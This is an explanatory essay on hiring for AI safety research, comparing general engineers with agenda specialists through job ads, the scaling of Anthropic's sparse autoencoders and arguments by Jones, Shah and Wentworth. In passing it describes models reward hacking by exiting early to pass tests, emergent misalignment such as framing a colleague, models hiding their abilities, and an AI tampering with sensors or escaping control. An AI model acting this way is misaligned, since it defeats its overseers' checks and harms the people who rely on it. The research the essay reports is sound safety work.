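# Generalist Research Engineers or Agenda Specialists: Whom Should AI Safety Organizations Hire?

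## The roles and the choice an organization faces

Technical AI safety research studies AI systems through experiments, mathematics and software, with the aim of keeping them from doing serious harm. AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes do this research, and they disagree about whom to hire. Suppose a team has money for one more person and has two finalists. One is an excellent software engineer who has built large, dependable systems but has never worked on AI safety. The other has spent three years on a single line of safety research and writes passable code. The team's planned experiments would probably run sooner and break less often with the engineer. The researcher is more likely to know that someone tried one of those experiments two years ago, and why it failed.

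### Research agendas

People in the field call such a line of research an agenda: a sustained body of work with its own problem, methods and assumptions. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series and a project of the group Arb Research, has short entries for several dozen of them. Three examples:

- Reverse engineering, the core of what researchers call mechanistic interpretability: take a trained model apart into interacting components, work out what each one computes, and test whether it really causes the behavior.
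- Debate: train AI systems to argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones.
- Agent foundations: find mathematical definitions of notions such as agency and optimization that a plan for controlling very capable AI might need.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* says that its compilers are not specialists in most of the field and spent about two hours on each entry, which is enough for an overview. Even in an overview, it is hard to say where one agenda stops. Interpretability alone takes up more than ten entries. Two agendas can share tools but differ over what is worth finding out. Pragmatic interpretability, for example, uses much the same skills as reverse engineering, according to the review's website, but its practitioners build quick detectors for things like hidden goals instead of trying to explain the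 whole model.

For a sense of what there is to know inside one agenda, take the AI Security Institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* (2025), a plan of work that starts from debate. The institute is a research body within the British government. The problem its team addresses is an AI system that pursues, on its own and outside human control, a course that could end in egregious harm. The method is to write out the argument that training by debate would make such a system honest, and then to look for holes. Four claims have to hold:

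1. The systems have learned to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers.
3. Behavior stays much the same after deployment.
4. Being right most of the time is enough for safety.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies the argument to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. One known weakness is the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument that an honest debater would need exponentially longer to refute, so the honest debater loses in some versions of the game.

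A newcomer could learn the four claims in an afternoon. Learning which of them is likely to fail, and which repairs have already failed, presumably takes much longer, and three years of work on an agenda should teach that. But an organization can pursue one agenda without hiring only specialists in it. The institute's team wrote that most of its open questions make sense without the full picture, and it looked for complexity theorists and game theorists to work on them.

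### What engineers and scientists do

The AI Security Institute hires for two technical research roles and describes them in its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed in September 2026. Research scientists lead the technical direction by choosing the questions, designing the experiments and taking responsibility for the conclusions. Research engineers lead execution. They build the systems and code that let those experiments run at scale, and they are responsible for reliability, speed and reproducibility. Staff may span the two roles or alternate between them.

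A few months earlier, the AI Security Institute had set separate requirements for similar roles in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement for the Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests and monitoring of AI models remain reliable. Scientists had to write good research proposals, find the flaws in safety claims, and show research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth doing before the results are in. Engineers had to write production-quality Python, have worked with large language models at scale, and understand what scientists need from their tools. The requirements still overlapped considerably, as both roles involved writing machine learning code and being able to supervise AI agents and check their work. Candidates indicated on the application form which role they leaned toward.

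Two more general advertisements from the AI Security Institute, *Research Scientist, AISI* and *Research Engineer, AISI*, offer the same salary range, £85,000 to £135,000. Both list research experience in AI safety as desirable but not essential, so at least on paper, the institute would hire either a scientist or an engineer from outside the field.

Job advertisements are weak evidence of what people do at work, and job titles are weaker still. In *The AI Roles Continuum*, Piskala (2026) drew on public job descriptions from large AI companies and found that scientists typically need an advanced degree and a publication record, while engineers typically do not need a doctorate. But Piskala also cites a research scientist at Meta who mainly wrote backend software and tools. Piskala argues for blurring the roles in this position paper, so the examples favor that view, though this one is enough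 to show that a job title does not determine what the work is.

### One experiment from idea to write-up

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the Model Transparency team, shows the tasks in more detail. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had found that models which learn to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning (training by reward) go on to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom had no access to Claude's weights or to the details of Anthropic's training, so they could not tell whether the effect was general. They set out to reproduce it with open models. Golechha and Black share equal credit. The split below applies the institute's role descriptions to the tasks, and the three may have divided them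 quite differently.

The scientist starts by recognizing that follow-up work can't proceed until this question is answered, and by choosing models that can be used to answer it. The team chose Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage of training, so that it could follow Anthropic's sequence without training a model from scratch. It added OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models to cover more capable systems. It decided to tell the models about the cheats either by describing them in the prompt or by further training on about 70,000 synthetic documents that mention them. For comparison, it ran the same training with the cheats disabled.

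An engineer then has to make all this run. The team built a sandbox of coding problems with three deliberate loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success code before the tests could check it. To get consistent cheating, the team had to switch to a harder set of problems and filter them until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. It built on an open-source training library and changed how the training steps overlapped and shared data, which sped up training significantly. Speed mattered because the plan was to train four models at three settings of one training parameter, then train the same four twice each with the synthetic documents.

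Some of the work doesn't fit neatly into either role. The evaluations the team reused from Anthropic's study sometimes marked gibberish or a misread question as misalignment. Finding such errors requires reading transcripts, and fixing them requires code, but deciding what should count as misalignment is a scientific judgment. A misconfiguration also combined the two ways of telling the models about the cheats, and the resulting runs produced the most egregiously misaligned models in the study. An engineer might have discarded those runs because of the error, and a scientist who hadn't checked the configuration might have misinterpreted them.

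Interpreting the results is again the scientist's job. In one run the overall misalignment score was 12.8%, mostly because of a single evaluation, on framing a colleague, where the rate was 65%. On three others the rate was between 2.5% and 5.5%. Golechha and colleagues therefore reported consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment, told readers that they had picked the most alarming transcripts by hand, and released their code.

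One person can both design and run the experiments. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a paper on what happens when training rewards misbehavior, Khursheed and Roger (2026) report that Khursheed designed the experiments, ran them and wrote the paper, while AI assistants wrote code and Roger supervised and gave feedback.

### Three choices that look like one

Whichever finalist the team picks, it settles three questions at once, and people who argue about hiring often treat them as a single question.

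- Will the person mainly do engineering or mainly do science?
- Does the job call for broad software or machine-learning skill, or for deep knowledge of one agenda?
- Will the person stay on one project, or move between projects as needs change?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. An engineer can be an agenda specialist. The AI Security Institute, when seeking Model Transparency engineers, counted experience building interpretability tools for models too large to fit in memory in a candidate's favor. In its *Research Engineer* advertisement, the institute hoped that an engineer on its Societal Impacts team would have a different kind of deep knowledge, in a field such as criminology or economics that most machine-learning engineers never study. In its general advertisement for scientists, by contrast, the institute asked for a record of original research in machine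 learning or a related field, but not for work on any particular agenda.

Engineers with broad skills do not necessarily move between research areas. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, opened its *Senior Research Engineer* post, which pays $150,000 to $250,000 a year, to experienced software engineers who want to switch to AI safety. But the new hire joins one existing workstream, such as the one on detecting deception, and leads projects there. By contrast, the *Research Engineer* post advertised by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, covers honesty, robustness, transparency and hidden backdoors in models. Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, told engineers in an older advertisement that they might embed with more than one research team.

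Scientists can also move between topics. The Model Transparency team's recent work includes research on models that hide their abilities and models that behave differently under test, as well as the emergent misalignment study, so a scientist there may switch topics without leaving the team. FAR.AI explores a range of directions and scales up only the promising ones, so a scientist whose direction proves unpromising presumably has to take up another. By contrast, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* role focuses on one problem, the supervision of AI systems during training, though the company also wants the researcher to be a strong engineer.

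The team with two finalists may therefore have the wrong shortlist. If it wants the engineer because its experiments keep crashing, an engineer who already knows the agenda would be as good a hire or better. If it expects to drop the agenda within a year, it needs someone who can change subjects, and a scientist who has done so before might suit it better than an engineer who wants to stay on one subject.

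### Another meaning of "generalist"

Many people who wrote about AI safety hiring in 2026 used the word "generalist" for staff who do no technical research, such as program managers, recruiters, grantmakers, chiefs of staff and people who run organizations. The AI Security Institute (2026) used it similarly when it listed "talented generalists" on its chemical and biological team alongside machine-learning researchers and engineers, software engineers, virologists and policy specialists. Some of those writers hold that generalists are harder to find than researchers. They may be right, but their claim is about operations and program staff and has no bearing on whether a research team should prefer a general engineer to an agenda specialist.

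Some organizations and researchers favor strong general engineers, whom a team can assign to whatever project matters most at the time. Others favor agenda specialists because they think good research depends on deep knowledge of one problem. A third group rejects the split and hires for a single technical role. Anthropic, for example, uses one title, "member of technical staff," according to Piskala.

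## The case for hiring strong general engineers

The case for general engineers rests on four claims:

1. Safety research now depends on experiments with large AI models.
2. Those experiments are short of engineering more than they are short of ideas.
3. Engineering skill carries over from one agenda to another.
4. A strong engineer can learn the field on the job faster than a safety researcher can become a strong engineer.

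An organization that accepts all four should hire the best engineers it can find and teach them about AI safety. If an agenda then fails, the same engineers can work on the next one. Supporters mostly offer evidence about how much engineering the experiments need. They offer much less evidence about how long engineers and specialists take to learn each other's skills, and the conclusion depends on those times. If a specialist could learn the engineering in six months, the organization might as well hire the specialist.

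### Andy Jones's appeal in 2021

Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, wrote publicly in late 2021 that the company would have liked more researchers and operations staff, but that a shortage of great engineers was what limited its safety work. Several other safety organizations had told him the same.

Jones thought the shortage was new. Until OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 the previous year, people in AI safety could mostly only predict what might go wrong with powerful systems. GPT-3 was good at so many things that it might already have some of the problems of future systems, and researchers could run experiments to find out. But these experiments needed hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom software, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle projects of that size. Researchers used to write a rough prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up. Jones argued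 that this no longer worked, because even the prototype now took serious engineering.

Jones suggested that engineers ask themselves whether, with a few weeks' work, they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in it. Programmers submit such changes as pull requests, which the library's maintainers review. Jones liked the test because it resembled what he and his colleagues did all day. Anyone who could write a substantial pull request to PyTorch, a widely used library, could probably write one for Anthropic's internal code. He also asked people what they thought about AI and the future, and hoped for a nuanced answer.

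Nothing in the test concerns a research agenda. Every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining AI safety. Jones's only two firm requirements were being a great software engineer and being easy to get on with. Experience with distributed systems, ease with research papers and even concern about AI safety were welcome but not required. Ideally, the new engineer would also have deep experience in an area the team lacked, such as security, data or social science. Jones recalled that no new hire had excited his colleagues more than an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

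Jones told a developer who knew almost no machine learning that someone comfortable with calculus, linear algebra and probability would need the equivalent of a few months' full-time study before machine learning stopped being the main obstacle to a job as a machine-learning engineer. He didn't estimate how long a safety researcher would need to become a strong engineer. He had planned a guide for people who could not yet pass his test, but it turned out to be much harder to write than he expected. This weakly suggests that engineering takes longer to learn than machine learning.

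### What his readers disputed

One reader objected that "great" was too vague, and that a programmer can be great without being able to contribute quickly to an unfamiliar library. Jones answered that he and several other engineers had seriously tried to define great engineering, but each definition had failed to capture the whole skill because so much of it is tacit. Another reader pointed out that the test also requires knowing a library well enough to see what it lacks, and suggested that organizations publish a hard practice problem instead. These objections matter in practice because an organization can only hire the best engineers if it can recognize them.

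Others doubted the shortage. One reader had attended effective altruism meetups in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area, where most people seemed to be software engineers. AI safety draws many of its staff from that movement. Jones replied that many such people did not know they were needed, and that Anthropic wanted "very, very good" engineers. He added that experience with numerical and distributed systems was rarer and more useful than experience with machine learning. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had recently received 500 applications for a machine-learning course. It expanded the course from 20 places to 30 and still rejected many people who seemed very promising.

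Anthropic caused some of the shortage itself by wanting staff in San Francisco for at least a quarter of each month, and Jones granted that it lost some talent this way. One experienced engineer who was raising a child wrote that they were not applying because they could only work remotely and part-time. Another reader asked why the engineers had to care about AI safety, when Anthropic was the kind of company that would attract talented people who didn't. If they don't have to, Anthropic can recruit from the whole software industry, and filling the jobs depends largely on money and persuasion.

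Jones was recruiting, and he relied on his own team's experience and on conversations. This is good evidence that Anthropic in 2021 could not find enough engineers who met its standard and could work in San Francisco, but it doesn't show whether other organizations should prefer engineers, or whether Anthropic still should.

### From one GPU to a production model

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), published in May 2024 by a team of 26 at Anthropic that included Jones, shows what this engineering is for. The team took a method that had worked on a tiny one-layer model and applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which customers were using. Many people had doubted that the method would scale. The engineering might have been too hard, or large models might have worked differently in some deeper way.

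A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in the list usually has no clear meaning. The hypothesis behind the method is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a model packs in many more of these directions than the space has dimensions. To find them, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder converts the activations $x$, a list of $D$ numbers, into a much longer list of $F$ feature activations $f_i(x)$, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the features' directions $d_i$:

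$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset. Training minimizes the average, over many tokens, of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term penalizes errors in reconstructing $x$. The right-hand term penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. Ideally, each feature then responds to one recognizable thing. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and pictures. The team trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

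The largest autoencoder was itself a very large network. Each feature needs $D$ numbers in the encoder and another $D$ in the decoder. Anthropic did not publish $D$ for Claude 3 Sonnet, but if it was 4,096, the autoencoder had about 275 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. At four bytes each, they fill 1.1 terabytes. Adam, the training algorithm the team used, stores two more numbers for every parameter, which brings the total to 3.3 terabytes. A GPU, the type of processor that trains such networks, might hold 80 gigabytes, so storing these numbers alone would take more than 40 GPUs.

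Anthropic's researchers considered the mathematics of autoencoders fairly simple but found the distributed computing hard, including how to divide the autoencoder's parameters among the GPUs. A single GPU had been enough for small models, according to Strad, a recent graduate who wrote up a recorded discussion among the researchers.

#### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Anthropic gave more detail in a post called *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. The figures from it here are second-hand, taken from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by OwnYourAI.com, which sells this kind of infrastructure.

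The team ran text through Claude, stored the activations and then trained the autoencoder on them in random order. In the original order, each training batch would contain many tokens from the same few documents, and the autoencoder might pick up patterns that come only from that order. But the team had 100 terabytes to shuffle (petabytes, in Strad's account), far more than fits in one machine's memory.

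The team's original program read the entire dataset each time it wrote one chunk of shuffled output. If a chunk can be no larger than 100 gigabytes, a 100-terabyte dataset needs 1,000 chunks, and the program has to read the whole dataset 1,000 times. This step was soon taking days.

The replacement worked in several passes and split the work between machines. In a simple version, the machines go through the data once and put each record into one of 1,000 piles at random. Then they load each pile into memory and shuffle it. They read every record twice instead of 1,000 times. If a machine can't manage 1,000 piles at once, it can split the records into 32 piles and then split each of those into 32 more, which takes one extra pass.

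According to Strad, the team built this only when shuffling was slowing its experiments enough to make a redesign worth the time. Research code is often written for a single experiment, so someone has to judge which parts will last, and the team considers that judgment important in a colleague. An engineer who has only built finished products may not have it yet.

#### Finding out what the features mean

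After training an autoencoder, researchers still have to work out what its features represent. They read the text that activates a feature most strongly and look for what the passages have in common. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 passages for each feature.

To find such passages, the team searched 100 million data points for millions of features. With 34 million features, that would be 3.4 quadrillion pairs of data points and features, but so few features are active at once that nearly all of the values are zero. If each data point is one token, about 30 billion nonzero values remain. The team divided the data among machines and combined their results over several passes.

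An engineer could do most of this without knowing what a feature is. Someone who has built a search engine or a large data warehouse would recognize both the shuffle and the search. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes later work of the same kind. Goodfire's engineers collected 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, by adapting an existing inference server, the software that runs a model for its users. Engineers in other agendas need similar skills, as the UK team did when it sped up training for its emergent misalignment study. Nobody seems to have measured how well engineering skills transfer between agendas, but these examples make it plausible that they do.

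#### The part that took knowledge of the agenda

Other parts of the project depended less on engineering. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published a month before the main results, the team listed what it had changed since its work on the one-layer model. The old method had often produced dead or nearly identical features when the autoencoder was large. The team believed the most important change was to the penalty. Earlier, it had fixed the length of every direction $d_i$ at one. Now it let the lengths vary and included the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$ in the penalty, which takes one line of code. Someone has to understand the method well to see that this line is the one to change, because without the factor the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making $f_i$ smaller and $d_i$ longer, leaving the rebuilt activations unchanged.

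Better infrastructure did not solve the problem of dead features either. In April, Anthropic reported that less than 1% of its features were dead, or never activated across 10 million samples. In the three autoencoders it published in May, the share was roughly 2% for the smallest, 35% for the middle one and 65% for the largest. The largest therefore had eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones. The team expected improvements to the training procedure to help.

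OpenAI's researchers, who were scaling autoencoders at about the same time, changed the method more radically. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they dropped the sparsity penalty and kept only the $k$ most active features for each token. With this change, reconstruction quality at the same level of sparsity improved faster as the autoencoder grew.

Even the decision to shuffle depends on research judgment. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* reports that it was unclear whether shuffling helped or hurt on a small model, and that the effect looked small either way. Anthropic considers shuffling important, and it may well matter more in large models, where neighboring tokens probably share more information. If it did not matter, the 100-terabyte shuffle would have had almost no benefit, despite the excellent engineering.

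Some of this engineering has since become easier. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire used less precise arithmetic to fit an autoencoder with 1,048,576 features onto a single GPU. That is as many features as the smallest of Anthropic's three autoencoders, though it covers one layer of a much smaller model.

The project supports the claim that engineering can be the main obstacle to turning a promising method into a result that matters. It gives weaker support for hiring engineers who only do engineering. The researchers in Strad's account preferred colleagues who could handle a wide range of engineering and scientific tasks over those with great skill in one narrow area, because their methods changed so often that narrow skills might soon be out of date. That reasoning applies to narrow engineers as much as to narrow scientists.

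### Google DeepMind's shortage of implementers

Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, makes a newer version of the argument. In December 2025, Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, asked him which roles were hardest to fill. Shah said that his team has plenty of ideas and knows what it needs to do, but has difficulty getting it done. Over the previous year or two, he said, the team had begun to need more people who want to do the obvious thing "and land it", and relatively fewer who want to work out the ideal solution and write a paper about it. In practice, the team needs more software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

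Landing a safety measure means getting it into Gemini, Google's main AI model, and keeping it there. Google has to produce one set of model weights, running on one serving system, that meets perhaps 100 requirements at once, including following instructions, speaking many languages, running fast and being safe. A change that improves one of these often damages others in ways nobody predicted. Among 100 requirements there are 4,950 pairs that could interact, so whoever lands a measure can spend far more time checking for damage than writing the measure. As a result, the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update because they don't change the weights, but they can't solve every problem.

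Shah's shortage is different from the one Jones described. Jones needed engineers so that researchers could run experiments at all, while Shah needs them to put existing measures into a product. A small nonprofit with no product of its own can't have Shah's problem, though it may have Jones's.

Shah's team still needs research skills. It has to test whether a safety measure works, so it must build good evaluations and avoid tuning the measure to them, which takes conceptual ability and research taste. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Shah stresses that his opinions are his own. He is well placed to know what his team lacks, and his account fits what the team was doing. In early 2025 he had described its work mainly as "roofshots", simple or obvious projects that improve safety a good deal if people foresee the need and execute well. The team planned to hire mostly engineers at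 first that year, with a more even split later.

The team was also willing to teach people the field. In the same round, it did not expect applicants to have read hundreds of papers and posts on alignment, or to have their own agenda. It wanted them to understand why alignment might be a problem and to reason well about AI systems that do not exist yet. An interviewer might ask a confusing question with no correct answer to see how the applicant approached it. A strong engineer could fail that interview, so DeepMind's practice supports learning the field on the job only for engineers who already think well about such questions.

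### Hiring excellent people and adapting the team

When the team advertised again in July 2026, it said it wanted to hire excellent people and then adapt the team to maximize their impact. Most employers instead define a vacancy and look for someone who fits it. The team's approach makes sense if excellent people are rarer than useful projects and the managers can find a good project for almost anyone they hire.

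A team that adapts to its people could let a brilliant specialist build a group around their agenda, so its adaptability isn't evidence for hiring general engineers. DeepMind said it had no single type of person in mind. It said that some roles depend more on engineering and that researchers also have to be fairly skilled engineers, though it mostly cares how productive people are with coding agents. Applicants with no background in AI safety had to explain why they wanted to move into it.

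According to a footnote, the team has less flexibility than it used to because it has taken on more ongoing responsibilities. The team still hires mainly by the same principle. In early 2025, most members could choose their own topics if they persuaded Shah that the project might do some good and found enough colleagues to join them. That freedom is harder to offer when some of the work has to continue regardless of who is on the team. For instance, someone has to maintain a monitoring system that Google relies on, even if every new hire would prefer to study something else.

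The team now puts more of its work into real products, which probably explains both its loss of flexibility and its shortage of implementers. It expects this trend to continue. If it does, the team's reason for hiring engineers changes. The original argument was that engineers could move to whatever mattered most. A team with many ongoing duties may instead value them for staying and keeping a system running.

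### Landing a known measure and finding a new one

Shah's account is good evidence about who his team should hire next, because a team with more good ideas than it can put into practice gains little from another one. But it doesn't follow that good ideas are plentiful elsewhere, or that his team will always have enough of them.

Shah gave an example of how an obvious idea can turn out to be wrong, while arguing that companies should not bind themselves to fixed safety commitments. Two or three years before the interview, many people wanted to add more alignment research to AI models' training data so that the models would be better at helping with that research. Opinion has since nearly reversed, and many would now rather filter such material out, because a model might learn from it to act like a malicious AI or to get around the safety measures its developers plan to use. Noticing this problem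 takes a different skill from implementing ideas, and if the current view is right, an excellent engineer who had quickly implemented the original idea would have made things worse.

A team can also get its ideas from outside. When Wiblin asked which external research had been most useful, Shah named Redwood Research's work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood contributed a way to compare monitoring schemes and a distinction between models developers can trust and more capable ones they can't. DeepMind could concentrate on implementation partly because people elsewhere had worked out what to implement. Some organizations can't hire on that basis because they have to produce the ideas themselves.

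The team has also sometimes been slow to find a direction. In its July 2026 advertisement, it said its focus on future AI systems had probably made it late to some valuable work on present ones. More implementers would not have helped much, because the team had to see the opportunity before anyone could build anything.

People who followed Anthropic's autoencoder work disagreed in a similar way about what the engineering had achieved. *EIS XIII* (2024) argued that the scaled-up autoencoders had produced striking examples but had not yet been shown to help with diagnosing and debugging models, the uses that could make AI safer. A comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* said that Anthropic's interpretability work of the following year had few new concepts and was mostly "a triumph of engineering schlep", along with massive computing power and painstaking manual analysis.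 A supporter of general engineers could take that as a compliment, since the work achieved a lot with few new ideas. The same discussion contrasted DeepMind, which had lost enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders because it judged them by their immediate usefulness, with Anthropic, which saw them as a step toward a much more ambitious goal. Both companies had the engineers to scale the method but disagreed about whether it was worth scaling.

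## The case for hiring specialists in one agenda

Google DeepMind and Anthropic had to judge sparse autoencoders as a method to decide whether to go on with them, and better engineering could not have settled that question. The argument for specialists is that such judgments take knowledge a good engineer lacks and can't easily look up, because researchers learn it by working on an agenda and write little of it down. A specialist should know which approaches have failed, which results are artifacts of the experimental setup, which threat the work should address, and which experiment would change anyone's mind.

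### What a specialist knows

People who use a method every day can see problems that the literature rarely mentions. An engineer who joined an interpretability team in late 2024 and read up on sparse autoencoders would have found promising applications. One group had used autoencoders to find and remove bias in a classifier, and another had used them to find misaligned features in a model of human preferences. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) pointed out that each of these studies examined a single example, with comparisons of varying rigor, and that there were surprisingly few negative results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in 2025 that anyone who typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, would find that the active features didn't quite match any crisp explanation. By then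 several groups had published failures, so the engineer could have learned about the problems by reading, and specialists no longer had this part of their advantage.

Smith and colleagues also ran into an artifact when training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognize prompts from users with harmful intentions. The harmful and harmless prompts came from two public datasets that differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team noticed this by looking at which autoencoder features its probes relied on, and then made the formatting uniform. But it may not have needed interpretability to find the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could identify such flaws about as well, and an experienced data scientist would probably know to look for them.

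Other artifacts are harder for someone outside the agenda to spot. Most studies judged an autoencoder by measures such as how accurately it rebuilt the model's activations, so an engineer would naturally have taken a falling reconstruction error for progress. Because real models have no list of true features to check against, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of them. Designing that test required someone to suspect that the usual score was missing something.

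Knowing the threat matters most when the obvious fix doesn't address it. When a model misbehaves in training, an engineer's natural response is to penalize the behavior and train again. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, argues in *Returning to ARC* that this may produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid the penalty. A capable enough model then has a reason to stop people from noticing what it does or regaining control. Christiano sees no conceptual gap between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over a government. ARC's agenda addresses the case where penalties stop working. A newcomer who missed this might build an excellent system for catching and penalizing bad behavior without addressing ARC's problem.

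The choice of experiment can also depend on knowing what evidence both sides of a dispute would accept. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether someone who already had the ordinary methods would gain anything by adding probes built from autoencoder features. They compared combinations of methods with and without autoencoders, and the ones with autoencoders did not consistently do better. Supporters can't easily explain this away, because even a method that usually does worse would improve the combination if it sometimes caught what the others missed. The team could instead have listed the datasets on which autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones. That would have pleased supporters, but skeptics could have attributed those wins to luck.

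Nobody in these episodes measured how long an outsider would have taken to see the same things. An outsider could learn Christiano's account of the threat from a blog post. The suspicion that led to the 9% result probably takes longer to develop, since the standard scores give no reason for it.

### Wentworth's argument about selection

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on theory, makes a more radical complaint about hiring in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He thinks the usual ways of bringing people into the field lose those who could make progress on its hardest problems. He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth thinks they work on easy problems rather than ones that plausibly stand between humanity and survival. He takes this as given, linking to other posts that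 argue for it, and tries to explain how it came about.

The explanation starts with two hypothetical newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people see is misleading. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small, tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he keeps going, and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see Bob's results, even though it is hard to measure how much they help humanity survive. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people like Bob.

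Wentworth grants that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were the right ones. The selection story therefore shows only that the number of people who work on a problem is poor evidence of its importance, and it can't show that Bob's work is unimportant.

The post is mostly about newcomers and their funders, but its argument also applies to employers. An organization that hires for immediate output will prefer Bob, who has something to show, to Alice, who has a good understanding of why she failed. One reader added that company teams do engineering-heavy work, so they select very good engineers, who can make quick progress on well-defined problems without spending much time on which direction is worth taking. Andy Jones's pull-request test would select for the same kind of engineer. Wentworth sees a similar pressure at the top of companies, where a chief executive who wants to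 win the race to build AGI and also needs a safety strategy will tend to endorse the safety thinker whose views are easier to reconcile with racing.

Besides selection, Wentworth argues, newcomers also turn away from hard problems on their own. A third invented researcher, Carol, realizes that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases, nobody could detect the failure, so it couldn't be corrected by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether a solution could avoid relying on the sensors at all, but she sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. She then justifies her choice by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty, or by hoping that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. If someone argues her out of one justification, she will find another.

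#### Whom Wentworth would recruit

People who can see a way into a hard problem have less reason to avoid it. In Wentworth's experience, those people are most often physicists, and Wentworth cites the attendees of ILIAD, a theory conference. Wentworth blames the shortage of such people on university effective altruism clubs, which had been the main route into the field and mostly attracted fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. Wentworth would recruit people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc and have them form a community largely separate from the existing field. Their technical level matters more than their degree (Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree), but Wentworth has tried training people and now thinks nothing can replace years of technical study.

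In the comments on the post, Wentworth explained that the main reason for choosing physicists was their extensive knowledge of applied mathematics, not their raw intelligence. People usually start making progress on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand and applying the tools that work there.

This argument favors hiring people who think a certain way, and it gives little support to hiring for loyalty to an agenda. A researcher with three good years on debate corresponds to Bob. Wentworth might reject both finalists from the start of this article, the engineer for lacking theory and the specialist for choosing a problem that yields results.

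### What his critics answered

Some readers replied that the field had already tried this, with little result. One of them had organized a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that accept correction, and sought out mathematics olympiad medalists and students from the École normale supérieure in Paris. The people who later succeeded in the field were mostly others who cared about the problem, knew its literature, reasoned carefully and were willing to share their work online. The same reader thought that Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist who had worked on safety at OpenAI, had applied techniques from his old field and had not helped much.

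This is evidence against choosing people for talent alone. It is weaker evidence against Wentworth's proposal, because the students didn't have years of technical study and Aaronson is one person. Another reader, who knew the French recruiting effort, said it had not tried to find PhD students, and that the physicists Wentworth had met already wanted to work on alignment. Motivation may explain both experiences. If so, an organization should look for physicists who have become interested in alignment on their own, and there may not be many.

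Another reply is that the hard problems do need unusual people, but that their rare quality is a willingness to stay confused for years with nothing to publish. Einstein, for example, took about ten years to get from a first inkling of relativity to the special theory, and nearly gave up several times. Someone else objected that such stories come from people who succeeded, and that plenty of obsessed people may have spent their years on the wrong thing. A hiring manager would have trouble telling those who will succeed from those who won't, since neither group has any output to show.

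Others rejected the premise. The reader who had organized the symposium thought draft legislation, companies' safety commitments and demonstrations of deceptive models had reduced risk more than theory had, and that none of these needed advanced physics. A later reviewer scored the post −4, said that much of what Wentworth condemns is researchers correctly prioritizing tractable problems, and said the post was wrong about the technical background of the people at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. A second reviewer scored it +4 and found its account of flinching insightful, but thought people with well-developed research taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the central problem.

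The disagreement depends on whether methods that work on today's models can be improved step by step until they work on much more capable ones. If they can, Bob is doing useful work and an organization should hire more people like him. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. An organization that accepts this estimate has a reason to employ some people like Alice, but not to stop employing Bob.

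### Hiring at organizations with one theory

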